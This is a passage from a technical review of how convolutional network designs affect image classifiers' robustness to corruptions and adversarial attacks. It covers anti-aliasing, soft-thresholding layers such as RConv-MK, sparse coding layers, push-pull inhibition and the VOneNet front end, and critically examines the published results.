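$$\mathrm{QReLU}(z)=\max\big(z+\max(-z_{0.4},\,0),\;0\big)$$

Here $z_{0.4}$ is the value that 40% of the channel lies below, so at least 60% of the values always pass through.

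The tests used CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs, with two architectures and both norms. The adversarial training used ℓ∞ attacks only. For ResNet-50, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was as follows (in per cent; strengths are on the paper's own scale, so the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ columns are not comparable with each other):

| Dataset | Network | Clean | ℓ∞, strength 2 | ℓ∞, strength 8 | ℓ2, strength 2 | ℓ2, strength 8 |
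|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.6 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Anti-aliased | 87.4 | 61.7 | 5.7 | 67.4 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | 83.6 | 74.7 | 42.1 | 69.1 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 83.0 | 74.2 | 39.5 | 74.6 | 38.3 |
| TinyImageNet | Ordinary | 66.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 16.9 | 0.4 |
| TinyImageNet | Anti-aliased | 48.5 | 21.8 | 0.3 | 36.7 | 14.0 |
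| TinyImageNet | Adversarially trained | 55.6 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 48.1 | 26.3 |
| TinyImageNet | Both | 57.0 | 45.6 | 15.5 | 55.0 | 47.1 |

Without adversarial training, the anti-aliased network withstood weak attacks much better than the ordinary one, but it lost 6 points of accuracy on clean images in CIFAR-10 and 18 in TinyImageNet. Strong ℓ∞ attacks still defeated it almost completely. In most cases, anti-aliasing added 10% to 30% to training time, while adversarial training added 200% to 300%.

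Adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest ℓ2 attack by 3 to 21 points and lowered it under the strongest ℓ∞ attack by 1 to 3 points, across both datasets and architectures. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba attribute the drop under the ℓ∞ attack to plain adversarial training being able to specialise in exactly the attack it trains on. They interpret the ℓ2 gain as a sign that anti-aliasing helps a network resist attacks it has not seen. The experiment did not include a network adversarially trained on ℓ2 attacks, which would have been a harder comparison.

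Some of the ℓ2 results should also be checked with a stronger attack. On TinyImageNet, the combined network lost only 8 points when the ℓ2 strength rose from 2 to 8, while the network with adversarial training alone lost 22. The small drop may mean that the combined network is robust, or that PGD had trouble finding useful gradients. Croce and Hein found that gradients can vanish under the standard loss even in ordinary differentiable networks, so gradient masking remains possible despite Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's argument that every part of the network is differentiable and trains normally. AutoAttack would have been a better test because it uses a rescaled loss and includes an attack that doesn't need gradients.

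The results also cannot establish that aliasing alone was responsible for the fragility. In ResNet-50, blurring alone gave considerably less robustness than blurring with QReLU. QReLU lets more of the signal through unchanged, which could make a network more stable for reasons unrelated to sampling. Blurring also suppresses high-frequency perturbations whether or not a stride follows. Aliasing is not necessary for adversarial examples, since the fully connected networks of Szegedy and colleagues had them without any strides.

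A simple calculation suggests that filtering alone gives limited protection. A perfect low-pass filter before a stride of 2 removes three quarters of all frequencies. By the rule in *Robustness of classifiers*, an attacker of a linear classifier who can use only a random quarter of the dimensions needs a perturbation √4 = 2 times as long. The remaining quarter isn't random, since it contains the low frequencies that carry most of the information in photographs, so the benefit of one filter is probably smaller. A deep network filters several times, but an increase of about this size would help against weak attacks and fail against strong ones. Experiments without adversarial training show roughly this pattern.

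### The case that shift invariance does harm

Anti-aliasing makes networks more shift-invariant, so by the argument of Singla and colleagues it should make them easier to attack, not harder.

The two positions concern different perturbations, so they conflict less than they appear to. In the example with one white or black dot, the best attack on the invariant classifier changes every pixel by the same small amount. This change has a frequency of zero, so an anti-aliasing filter doesn't remove it. The attack in the toy system of Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba uses the highest frequencies, which a blur removes. A filtered network could therefore become more robust to fine-grained perturbations but more vulnerable to faint changes over large areas.

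They do disagree about the net effect on a real network, and the evidence on that is mixed. Without adversarial training, the anti-aliased networks resisted weak attacks better, so any harm from greater invariance was smaller than the benefit of the other changes. The small losses in ℓ∞ robustness after adversarial training fit the prediction of Singla and colleagues, though they have other possible explanations. Gavrikov and Keuper's finding also fits the prediction: circular padding, which favours shift invariance, was less robust than the usual zero padding in every comparison.

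Polyphase selection can separate the effects of invariance and aliasing because it makes a network fully shift-invariant without filtering. If invariance itself is harmful, this network should be easier to attack than the same network with ordinary strides. If aliasing is the main problem, polyphase selection should make little difference and a low-pass filter should help.

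## Experiments that sort features by frequency and suppress weak responses

Blurring before a stride removes fine detail, whether that detail is noise or part of an object. Other layers filter features by strength instead. They transform the features so that a few large numbers carry most of the useful signal, then set the small numbers to zero, as engineers have long done to remove noise from photographs. RConv-MK, a design from 2022, builds this method into a replacement for the standard convolution layer, and its designers report fewer errors on clean, corrupted and attacked images.

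### Shrinking the small coefficients

Take a row of four pixels with the values 20, 20, 10, 10. Fine grain of strength 1 turns it into 21, 19, 11, 9. Any row of four pixels is a mixture of the four patterns below. The amount of each pattern, its coefficient, is the sum of the pixels with the pattern's signs, divided by 2:

| Pattern | Clean row | Noisy row | Noisy row after shrinking by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
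| + + + + | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| + + − − | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| + − − + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + − + − | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The clean row needs only two of the four patterns, which makes it sparse in this description. The grain appears in a coefficient that was zero before, and its small size gives it away. Soft thresholding moves every coefficient $x$ towards zero by a fixed amount $\tau$ and stops at zero:

$$S_\tau(x)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{sgn}(x)\,(|x|-\tau) & \text{if } |x|\ge\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

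With $\tau=2$, the rebuilt row is 18, 18, 10, 10. The grain is gone, but the step between the two halves has shrunk from 10 to 8 because thresholding also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. Applying the same threshold directly to the pixels would give 19, 17, 9, 7 and leave the grain in place, so the method depends on choosing good patterns. *WINNet* (2021), a denoising network, learns the patterns and thresholds from data, assuming that the few large coefficients hold the image content.

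Soft thresholding never enlarges a change, but it blocks one only where the coefficient is close to zero. If an attacker raises the coefficient of 30 to 31, the output rises from 28 to 29, so the whole change gets through. A threshold can remove much of the random noise in an input because the noise spreads over all the coefficients, most of which are small in a sparse description, but an attacker can concentrate changes on the large ones.

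### A sparse transform inside the layer

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses, works like the four patterns above but with cosine waves of increasing frequency. Earlier researchers applied it to the image before it entered the network, and had to set the noise level by hand. *LST-Net* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead replaces the convolution layers with a learnable sparse transform (LST), which works as follows:

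1. A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at each position. Its weights start as a DCT.
2. Soft thresholding with $\tau=0.0001$ removes the smallest values.
3. A depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately, applies four 3×3 kernels to every channel. They start as the four lowest-frequency DCT patterns of a 3×3 patch, out of nine.
4. Another 1×1 convolution sets the number of output channels. In the ResNet-50 version this step comes first.

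Training then adjusts all the weights, but the starting point strongly affects the error. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 164-layer LST-Net had an error of 21.9% when it started from the DCT and 28.9% from random weights. An ordinary ResNet of the same depth had an error of 26.1%.

Replacing the convolution layers of ResNet-50 lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 77.01 to 70.54 and its error on clean images from 23.85% to 22.78%. Corruption error fell most for pixelation, from 76 to 61. It fell by 7 to 9 points for each type of noise and by at most 6 points for blur.

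Thresholding contributed very little to this. When Li and colleagues trained the network without it, the mCE was 70.85, only 0.31 higher. Thresholding should remove noise, but the scores for all four kinds of noise were the same with and without it, to the nearest whole point. In the smaller ResNet-18, however, thresholding improved the noise scores by one or two points and the mCE by 0.45.

A simpler explanation is that the spatial step begins training as a mild low-pass filter. Of its four starting kernels, only the average responds to a one-pixel checkerboard, and only weakly. BlurPool, which is a low-pass filter by design, also helped most with noise and pixelation. However, training may move the kernels away from their starting values, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

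### Several kernel sizes and a normalised threshold

*Towards Robust 2D Convolution for Reliable Visual Recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces RConv-MK (robust convolution with multiple kernels), a follow-up to LST by the same five researchers. RConv-MK keeps LST's structure but changes two things.

The first change concerns the spatial step. Li and colleagues take the channels to run from low to high frequency after the DCT-like mixing, and divide them in that order in the ratio 1:3:2. The first group gets 5×5 kernels, the second 3×3 and the third 1×1. Out of 96 channels, these would be groups of 16, 48 and 32. Their reasoning is that a slow variation needs a wide window to be recognisable, while high-frequency features are mostly zero and need less computation. The ratio keeps the cost the same as with 3×3 kernels throughout, since the average number of weights per kernel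 is still nine:

$$\frac{1\times25+3\times9+2\times1}{6}=9$$

The first author's doctoral thesis, *Towards Reliable CNN Architecture Design for Visual Recognition* (Li, 2021), compared several ratios that require equal computation on ResNet-18. The chosen ratio had the lowest mCE, 78.74, while the highest was 79.72 and using only 3×3 kernels gave 79.38. The chosen ratio also performed best on clean images and under every attack.

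The second change replaces soft thresholding with a normalised version. The layer first subtracts the mean of each sample's features and divides by their standard deviation, then applies batch normalisation, and then the threshold of 0.0001. If a feature map contains the values 2, 4, 6, 8, and fog halves their contrast to 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, the first step turns both versions into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34. Without this step, batch normalisation would apply the mean and standard deviation of clean training images to both, and the foggy features would stay weak. The step does not separate signal from noise, because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks both by the same factor.

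On ResNet-50, RConv-MK reached an mCE of 67.91, and a clean error of 22.22%. Li and colleagues also trained variants with parts removed or changed:

| Layer | Kernels | Normalisation and threshold | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2d | Standard | None added | 23.85 | 77.01 |
| LST | 3×3 | Threshold | 22.78 | 70.54 |
| RConv variant | 5×5, 3×3, 1×1 | Neither | 23.31 | 70.93 |
| RConv variant | 5×5, 3×3, 1×1 | Threshold | 22.98 | 70.80 |
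| RConv variant | 5×5, 3×3, 1×1 | Per-sample normalisation | 22.76 | 70.34 |
| RConv variant | 3×3 | Both | 22.59 | 69.79 |
| RConv variant | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 (reversed) | Both | 23.10 | 70.81 |
| RConv-MK | 5×5, 3×3, 1×1 | Both | 22.22 | 67.91 |

These mCE values are averages over 19 corruptions, the usual 15 plus four extra. Over the usual 15 alone, the published scores average about 78.3 for Conv2d and 71.9 for LST. The gap between the two hardly changes, but the values in the table are not directly comparable with those for BlurPool and other layers.

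### Where the improvement comes from

Better clean accuracy explains part of the lower mCE. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error differs by 19.6 points and mCE by about 25, or roughly 1.3 points of mCE for each point of clean error. At that rate, RConv-MK's lower clean error accounts for about 2 of the 9.1 points by which it reduces ResNet-50's mCE. For ResNet-18, it accounts for most of the reduction. Li reports an mCE of 85.29 with ordinary convolution and 78.74 with RConv-MK, and the 4-point drop in clean error accounts for about 5 of those 6.6 points.

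LST accounts for 6.5 of the 9.1 points of improvement on ResNet-50, and the two new ideas add the other 2.6. Even LST's share is hard to attribute specifically to sorting and thresholding. CBAM, an add-on that learns to emphasise some channels and positions over others, does neither and still lowered the mCE of an ordinary ResNet-50 to 72.56.

The threshold is also far too small to have the effect its designers describe. If the features are roughly normally distributed with a variance of 1, about 0.008% of values fall between −0.0001 and 0.0001. In a map of 64 channels and 56×56 positions, the threshold would set about 16 of the 200,704 values to zero and shift the rest by 0.0001 standard deviations. Batch normalisation's learned scale could make the features smaller, but it would have to be about 0.0008 for the threshold to remove even 10% of them.

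At this size soft thresholding is practically the identity function, and its main difference from ReLU is that it lets negative values through. Some of the small benefit in *LST-Net* may come from that. In a 20-layer network on CIFAR-100, ReLU gave an error of 28.92% and soft thresholding 28.21%. Leaky ReLU, which has no threshold but lets a fraction of each negative value through, gave 28.37%. Parametric ReLU and ELU, which also pass negative values, did worse than ReLU, however, so this can't be the whole explanation. The search for the best threshold in the same network doesn't reveal much of a pattern either:

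| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 28.32 | 28.28 | 28.86 | 28.21 | 28.43 | 28.70 |

If the threshold were removing noise, making it a thousand times larger should clearly change the results, for better or worse. The jump at 0.001 looks more like ordinary variation between training runs.

The variants of RConv-MK don't isolate the effect of the threshold. Adding the threshold alone lowers the mCE by 0.13 and adding per-sample normalisation alone lowers it by 0.59, yet the full combination lowers it by 3.02. ResNet-18 shows the same pattern with smaller numbers, so the pattern is probably not due to chance. But the full combination also includes batch normalisation, which the variant with only per-sample normalisation seems to lack. No variant has both normalisations without the threshold. Given the size of the threshold,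 I expect that removing it from the full combination would make no measurable difference.

These experiments do not show that the first 1×1 convolution sorts features by spatial frequency. It starts as a DCT across the channels at one position, not across the image. Its first output adds up all the channels, and later outputs take differences between them. The channels of a learned network have no natural order, so rapid alternation between them need not correspond to fine detail in the picture. Something about the order of the outputs evidently does suit the large and small kernels. The best evidence is that reversing the kernels worsened the mCE from 67.91 to 70.81. Splitting the channels of an ordinary convolution into groups with different kernel sizes didn't help at all (77.17).

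All the evidence for RConv-MK comes from one group and includes no measure of variation between training runs, which makes differences of a few tenths of a point hard to interpret. The thesis lists the paper as a submission to the 2021 International Conference on Computer Vision. Li and colleagues posted their preprint in March 2022, and as of February 2026 its public record showed one version and no journal reference. The thesis and the preprint give identical figures for the main comparisons, so they count as a single set of experiments.

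### Accuracy under attack

For the attack tests, Li and colleagues gave each layer the same adversarial training, with ten-step PGD at 8/255 on a 34-layer wide residual network. They then attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD and ODI, a method that starts the attack from more varied points. The table shows the remaining accuracy in per cent:

| Layer | FGSM, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-10 | ODI, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 |
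|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2d | 57.31 | 47.05 | 45.94 | 24.00 |
| LST | 59.02 | 50.46 | 48.21 | 24.42 |
| RConv variant without normalisation or threshold | 57.71 | 49.60 | 48.08 | 25.06 |
| RConv variant with threshold only | 60.18 | 50.95 | 50.53 | 25.42 |
| RConv-MK | 60.67 | 52.64 | 51.05 | 26.63 |

RConv-MK gains 5.6 points over ordinary convolution under PGD on CIFAR-10, and 5.1 under the stronger ODI attack. Padding and kernel size made much less difference after adversarial training in Gavrikov and Keuper's experiments, so a gain this large would be notable if confirmed. However, the attack results are reported without clean accuracy. RConv-MK makes fewer errors than Conv2d after ordinary training, and a more accurate network can also score higher under attack.

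Li and colleagues write that thresholding helps because it acts as a "gradient mask". If they are right, some of the measured robustness isn't real. But the threshold is probably also too small to mask gradients effectively, because its gradient is zero only for the values it sets to zero, about 0.008% of all values. The variant with the threshold may therefore do better for some other reason, such as the treatment of negative values.

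The benefit of per-sample normalisation should be treated with caution because most of it seems to disappear under a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, going from the threshold-only variant to the full RConv-MK adds 1.7 points under PGD but only 0.5 under ODI, the stronger attack. The advantage also shrinks by about two thirds on CIFAR-100, and on both datasets with ResNet-18. Neither the thesis nor the main text of the preprint reports a test with AutoAttack, the obvious next step.

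The preprint adds a fifth column of results, AWP, in which Conv2d scores 56.17% and RConv-MK 58.22%. Li and colleagues list AWP among the attacks, but AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) is a training method. The scores are several points higher than those under PGD, which would be consistent with the column showing better-trained networks rather than a stronger attack. If so, RConv-MK's advantage with this training would be only 2 points, but the description is too unclear to tell.

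The thesis also assumes that a perturbation $\eta$ is random and high-frequency, and argues that adversarial perturbations fit this description because they behave like noise. The later preprint rightly drops this assumption. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* found that perturbations that fooled an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, and all of RConv-MK's attack tests use such networks.

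### Solving for a sparse code

A convolutional sparse coding layer takes the denoising idea more literally. An ordinary convolution asks how strongly each pattern matches the input. A sparse coding layer looks for the smallest set of patterns that together reproduce the input. With $x$ the input, $z$ the output and $\mathcal A(z)$ the input rebuilt from the layer's learned patterns, it solves

$$z_*=\arg\min_z\;\lambda\|z\|_1+\tfrac12\|x-\mathcal A(z)\|_2^2$$

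The first term penalises the sum of the absolute values in $z$, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, and the second penalises reconstruction error. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser output but allows a larger error.

The usual way to solve such problems repeats one simple step. It compares the input with the current reconstruction, correlates the difference with each pattern, and soft-thresholds the result:

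$$z^{t+1}=S_{\eta\lambda}\big(z^t+\eta\,\mathcal A^{\!\top}(x-\mathcal A(z^t))\big)$$

where $\eta$ here is a step size. If $z$ starts at zero, the first step is an ordinary convolution followed by a soft threshold. *Learned Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2017) turns a fixed number of these steps into the layers of a network and trains them together. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats each step as a layer in the same way and shows that a short version has the form of a ReLU network with a learned offset.

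The later steps matter when patterns overlap. Suppose two patterns of length 1 have an inner product of 0.8, and the input is exactly five times the first. A single convolution gives responses of 5 and 4, and a threshold of 1 reduces them to 4 and 3, so the second pattern still seems to be present. Solving the full problem with $\lambda=1$ gives 4 and 0. Subtracting four times the first pattern from the input leaves a remainder of length 1, and its inner product with the second pattern is 0.8, which is below the threshold.

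Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, replaced the first convolution of ResNet-18 with such a layer. They set $\lambda=0.1$ and ran two steps of FISTA, a faster version of the iteration above. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, going from 95.5% to 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.0% to 69.5% on ImageNet. Training on ImageNet was about 14% slower and needed 37.6 GB of memory instead of 24.1 GB.

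A theorem supports the design. If the clean input has a sufficiently sparse code and $\lambda$ is proportional to the size of the perturbation, the solution activates no pattern that the clean code lacks, and it moves by at most a constant times the perturbation's length. The theorem covers perturbations that an attacker chooses as well as random noise, but it assumes an exact solution, which two steps don't give. It also covers only one layer, so later layers can still amplify the small change that the first layer passes on.

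The theorem also suggests raising $\lambda$ when the input is noisy. Dai and colleagues did this after training, without changing the weights. Accuracy in per cent, averaged over five severities, was:

| Test set and noise | ResNet-18 | Sparse coding, $\lambda=0.1$ | Sparse coding, adjusted $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian | 44.4 | 50.6 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C, shot | 57.9 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
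| CIFAR-10-C, speckle | 62.2 | 67.1 | 71.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, impulse | 51.7 | 54.1 | 57.5 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian | 22.7 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| ImageNet-C, shot | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.6 |
| ImageNet-C, impulse | 17.4 | 19.1 | 22.0 |

This is much better evidence for thresholding than the RConv-MK experiments, because only $\lambda$ differs between the last two columns. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, the adjusted $\lambda$ rose from 0.49 at the mildest severity to 0.94 at the worst, five to nine times the value in training. So a threshold can remove noise if it is large enough for that noise. Solving the problem more exactly, with eight steps instead of two, also raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 1.8 points for Gaussian noise and 3.7 for impulse noise.

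Adjusting $\lambda$ requires information that a deployed network may not have. Dai and colleagues add the same type of noise to the training images, find the best $\lambda$ at each noise strength, and fit a line that predicts it from the reconstruction error. The line differs between types of noise, so the user has to know which type to expect. ResNet-18 had no comparable adjustment, so the fairer comparison leaves $\lambda$ at 0.1, where the gain is 2 to 6 points. The tests cover only additive noise, which suits the squared reconstruction error, and leave out blur, weather and compression.

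In *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the network learn $\lambda$ along with its weights. They report competitive accuracy on clean images and much better robustness to several perturbations on CIFAR and ImageNet. This avoids choosing $\lambda$ by hand during training, though the results of Dai and colleagues suggest that no single value suits every level of noise.

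The sparse coding layer alone gave almost no protection against adversarial attacks. Under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the network kept 0.11% accuracy, compared with 0.01% for ResNet-18. Dai and colleagues report 35.18% after tuning $\lambda$, but they computed the adversarial images against the network with $\lambda=0.1$, not the tuned one. The higher figure therefore measures resistance to an attack on a different version of the network. An attacker who knows the new $\lambda$ could compute new perturbations.

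## Experiments with filters modelled on the visual cortex

People can recognise objects through noise and fog that cause many image networks to fail, so some researchers copy the brain's visual system instead of deriving filters from signal theory. They mostly imitate the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many V1 cells respond to an edge or stripe at a particular position and angle. Trained networks often develop similar filters in their first layer, so the redesigns mainly add features that ordinary convolution lacks, such as inhibition and random variation between responses.

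### Push-pull inhibition

A V1 cell that responds to a bright stripe on a dark background may also receive inhibition from cells that respond to the negative of that pattern, a dark stripe on a bright background. Neuroscientists call this push-pull inhibition. The first push-pull layer for convolutional networks appeared in 2020 and imitates it with two kernels:

$$P(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(k*x)-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\bar k*x)$$

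Here $*$ is convolution, $k$ is the push kernel, and $\alpha$ is the inhibition strength. The pull kernel $\bar k$ is a negated and enlarged copy of $k$, so it adds no trainable weights.

The pull kernel has to differ from the push kernel in more than its sign. If it were an exact negative of the same size, at most one of the two responses could be positive at any position, and with $\alpha=1$ the layer would reduce to an ordinary convolution.

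Take the push kernel (−1, 0, 1), the wider pull kernel (1, 1, 0, −1, −1)/2, and $\alpha=1$:

| Five pixels in a row | Push response | Pull response | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean edge: 10, 10, 15, 20, 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Noise on a flat surface: 13, 9, 10, 11, 8 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The edge produces a pull response of −10, which ReLU sets to zero, so the edge survives in full. The noise excites both kernels and mostly cancels. But with independent Gaussian noise on every pixel, this pull kernel is active at only a quarter of the positions where noise excites the push kernel, and the noise passes through unchanged at the rest.

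The 2020 layer replaced the first convolution layer of several networks, which were trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on 19 corruptions. In a 56-layer residual network, it cut the error under Gaussian noise from 56.7% to 44.9% and the average error over all corruptions from 28.6% to 26.3%. Error rose from 6.6% to 7.0% on clean images, from 14.6% to 15.9% under fog, and from 24.9% to 26.9% under reduced contrast. These results used $\alpha=1$. When $\alpha$ was learned instead, the 56-layer network kept most of the gain, but a 20-layer network made more errors on corrupted images than it did with ordinary convolution.

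### PushPull-Net and the comparison with blurring

Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024), in *PushPull-Net*, kept the two kernels the same size and widened the inhibition by averaging instead. With $w$ the push kernel, $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ its largest and smallest weights, and $A$ an averaging filter of 3×3 or 5×5, their layer computes

$$w_{\text{pull}}=-w+w_{\max}+w_{\min}$$

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x*w)-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x*w_{\text{pull}}*A)+b$$

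If the push weights run from −2 to 2, the pull kernel is the exact negative of the push kernel. If they run from −1 to 3, the formula adds 2 to every negated weight, so the pull kernel usually responds to uniform brightness as well.

As in 2020, only the first layer of the network changes, but here the inhibition strength $\alpha$ is learned. Most of the learned values ended up close to zero, so most filters used little inhibition.

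Bennabhaktula and colleagues compared their layer with the 2020 version and with two blurring methods under the same training recipe. One is BlurPool, and the other is a 2020 design that blurs features before the activation function. The table shows the error of each ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C relative to an ordinary ResNet-50, so values below 1 are improvements:

| Corruption | PushPull-Net, 3×3 averaging | 2020 push-pull layer | BlurPool | Blur before activation |
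|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Defocus blur | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Fog | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pixelation | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| JPEG compression | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 0.967 | 0.996 | 0.962 | 0.938 |

The 2020 layer's gains on CIFAR-10 almost vanished on ImageNet. PushPull-Net did about as well as BlurPool while changing only one layer, but the other blurring method did clearly better. BlurPool was the best of these methods on CIFAR-10. All the networks trained for only 20 passes through the images, so the ranking might change with longer training.

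The layer is mainly meant to cancel noise, but it lowered ResNet-50's errors on the three types of noise by only 1% to 2%. Nearly 40% of the average improvement came from pixelated images alone. On CIFAR-10, errors under Gaussian and shot noise fell more, by 12% to 14%.

Errors increased on some corruptions. For a ResNet-18 with 3×3 averaging on ImageNet, they rose by 9% on fog, 8% on brightness and 1% on contrast. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they rose by 6%, 7% and 9% respectively. Networks with a low-pass filter in front also made more errors on fog and contrast.

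Experiments with fixed inhibition strengths also point to smoothing. When $\alpha$ is large, the combined filter passes mainly low frequencies. For a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes, fixed strengths from 0.5 to 6 lowered the relative corruption error by about 7% on average, but raised the clean error from 20.7% to about 25%. Learned strengths lowered the corruption error by 4% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. With fixed strengths, the layer did nearly as well without averaging in the pull path, so the wide inhibition that real cells receive seems to contribute little here.

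The improvement did not shrink when the training images were also distorted. Push-pull lowered ResNet-50's average error on corrupted images from 66.7% to 64.5% with ordinary training, and from 52.2% to 49.95% with PRIME, a strong augmentation method. Bennabhaktula and colleagues present 49.95% as the best mCE achieved by a ResNet-50, but they did not scale this average by AlexNet's error, so it isn't comparable with the mCE values of other studies.

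A later redesign removes the rectification altogether. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Scale Unrectified Push-Pull with Channel Attention for Enhanced Corruption Robustness*, subtract the raw pull response from the raw push response:

$$k*x-\alpha(\bar k*x)=(k-\alpha\bar k)*x$$

This is an ordinary convolution with a wider kernel. Since $\bar k$ is a negated, enlarged copy of the push kernel $k$, subtracting it adds a broad, smooth version of $k$ to the original kernel. Together with an attention module that reweights the channels, the change raised a ResNet-20's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 60.4% to 66.3% for noise and from 69.9% to 75.4% for blur. But accuracy fell from 66.7% to 62.1% on fog, from 49.9% to 46.9% on contrast, and from 82.1% to 79.5% on clean images.

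This is weak evidence for push-pull, because the study used the 2020 push-pull layer as its baseline and included no network with ordinary convolution. Ranabhat and colleagues also did not test the linear subtraction without the attention module. In tests by the 2020 layer's designers, the ResNet-20 with that layer reached nearly 92% accuracy on clean images, about ten points more than in this study.

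### A simulated visual cortex

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, built a fuller imitation of V1. They began by comparing 30 trained networks with recordings from 102 V1 cells in macaques. Networks whose internal responses better predicted those of the cells tended to be more accurate under very small attacks, with a correlation of 0.85.

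Adversarially trained networks predicted the cells' responses better than any of the others, although their training wasn't based on the brain. Similarity to V1 could therefore be a by-product of robustness, as smooth kernels seem to be. The correlation was still 0.73 without these networks, but that doesn't show whether similarity to V1 causes robustness or robustness causes the similarity.

The resulting design, VOneNet, replaces the first block of a standard network with a front end that works in three steps:

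1. A bank of Gabor filters processes the image. Each filter consists of stripes at one angle under a bell-shaped window.
2. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which apply ReLU to a filter's response. The other half imitate complex cells, which combine the squared responses of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. Complex cells respond to stripes wherever the light and dark bands fall.
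3. Every unit adds random noise with a variance equal to its response, as in real neurons.

A Gabor filter has the form

$$g(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x'+\varphi)$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are the coordinates after rotation to the filter's angle, $f$ is the frequency of the stripes, $\varphi$ shifts them sideways, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the size of the window. Dapello and colleagues drew these values at random from distributions measured in V1 and kept them fixed. A trained 1×1 convolution then reduces the number of channels, and the rest of the network trains as usual.

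The front end scales its responses to match the average V1 response to an image, 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds. At that level the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or 0.57, which is larger than the signal, so later layers have to combine many units to get a reliable answer.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The three rows for altered front ends come from the published differences:

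| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| VOneNet version of ResNet-50 | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |
| Same, without noise | 74.3 | 41.5 | 20.5 |
| Same, without high-frequency filters | 67.0 | 41.9 | 47.3 |
| Same, with filter values drawn uniformly | 71.2 | 38.9 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| ResNet-50, trained on adversarial noise and painted images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 |

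VOneNet was nearly as accurate under attack as an adversarially trained network, far more accurate on clean images, and took less computation to train. But the attacks were tiny, with ℓ∞ radii between 1/1020 and 1/255. The smaller is a quarter of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. The usual ImageNet radius of 4/255 is 4 to 16 times larger than these. Dapello and colleagues found that VOneNet's accuracy eventually fell to zero as the attacks grew.

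On corrupted images, the front end gained only 1.2 points, with gains on noise, blur and digital corruptions but not on weather. Training an unmodified ResNet-50 on adversarial noise and painted images gained 13.8 points.

### Separating the filters from the noise

The filters and nonlinearities alone raised accuracy under attack by about 4 points, from 16.4% to 20.5%, and adding the noise raised it by another 30.6 points. On corrupted images, the filters and nonlinearities alone raised accuracy by 2.7 points, but adding the noise lowered it by 1.5 points.

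Noise explains only part of the attack results. When Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, the improvement averaged over attacks and corruptions was less than half of VOneNet's. The noise evidently works better with VOneNet's filters than with learned ones.

Random noise can mask gradients, so the attack averaged ten gradient samples at every step. Dapello and colleagues also switched the noise off during the attack and the test, and more than half of the gain remained. Training with noise had apparently made the later layers less sensitive to small changes in the front end's output.

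The advantage mostly disappears at standard attack strengths. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the V1 front end before a small convolutional network and attacked it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They also tried a wavelet scattering transform, a fixed mathematical filter bank that needs no measurements from animals, followed by Gaussian noise of constant strength. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

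| Front end or training | Noise | Clean | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | None | 64.4 | 0.9 |
| V1 | Neuronal | 58.7 | 9.5 |
| V1 | Gaussian, 0.35 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Wavelets | None | 76.4 | 0.0 |
| Wavelets | Gaussian, 0.1 | 56.3 | 20.7 |
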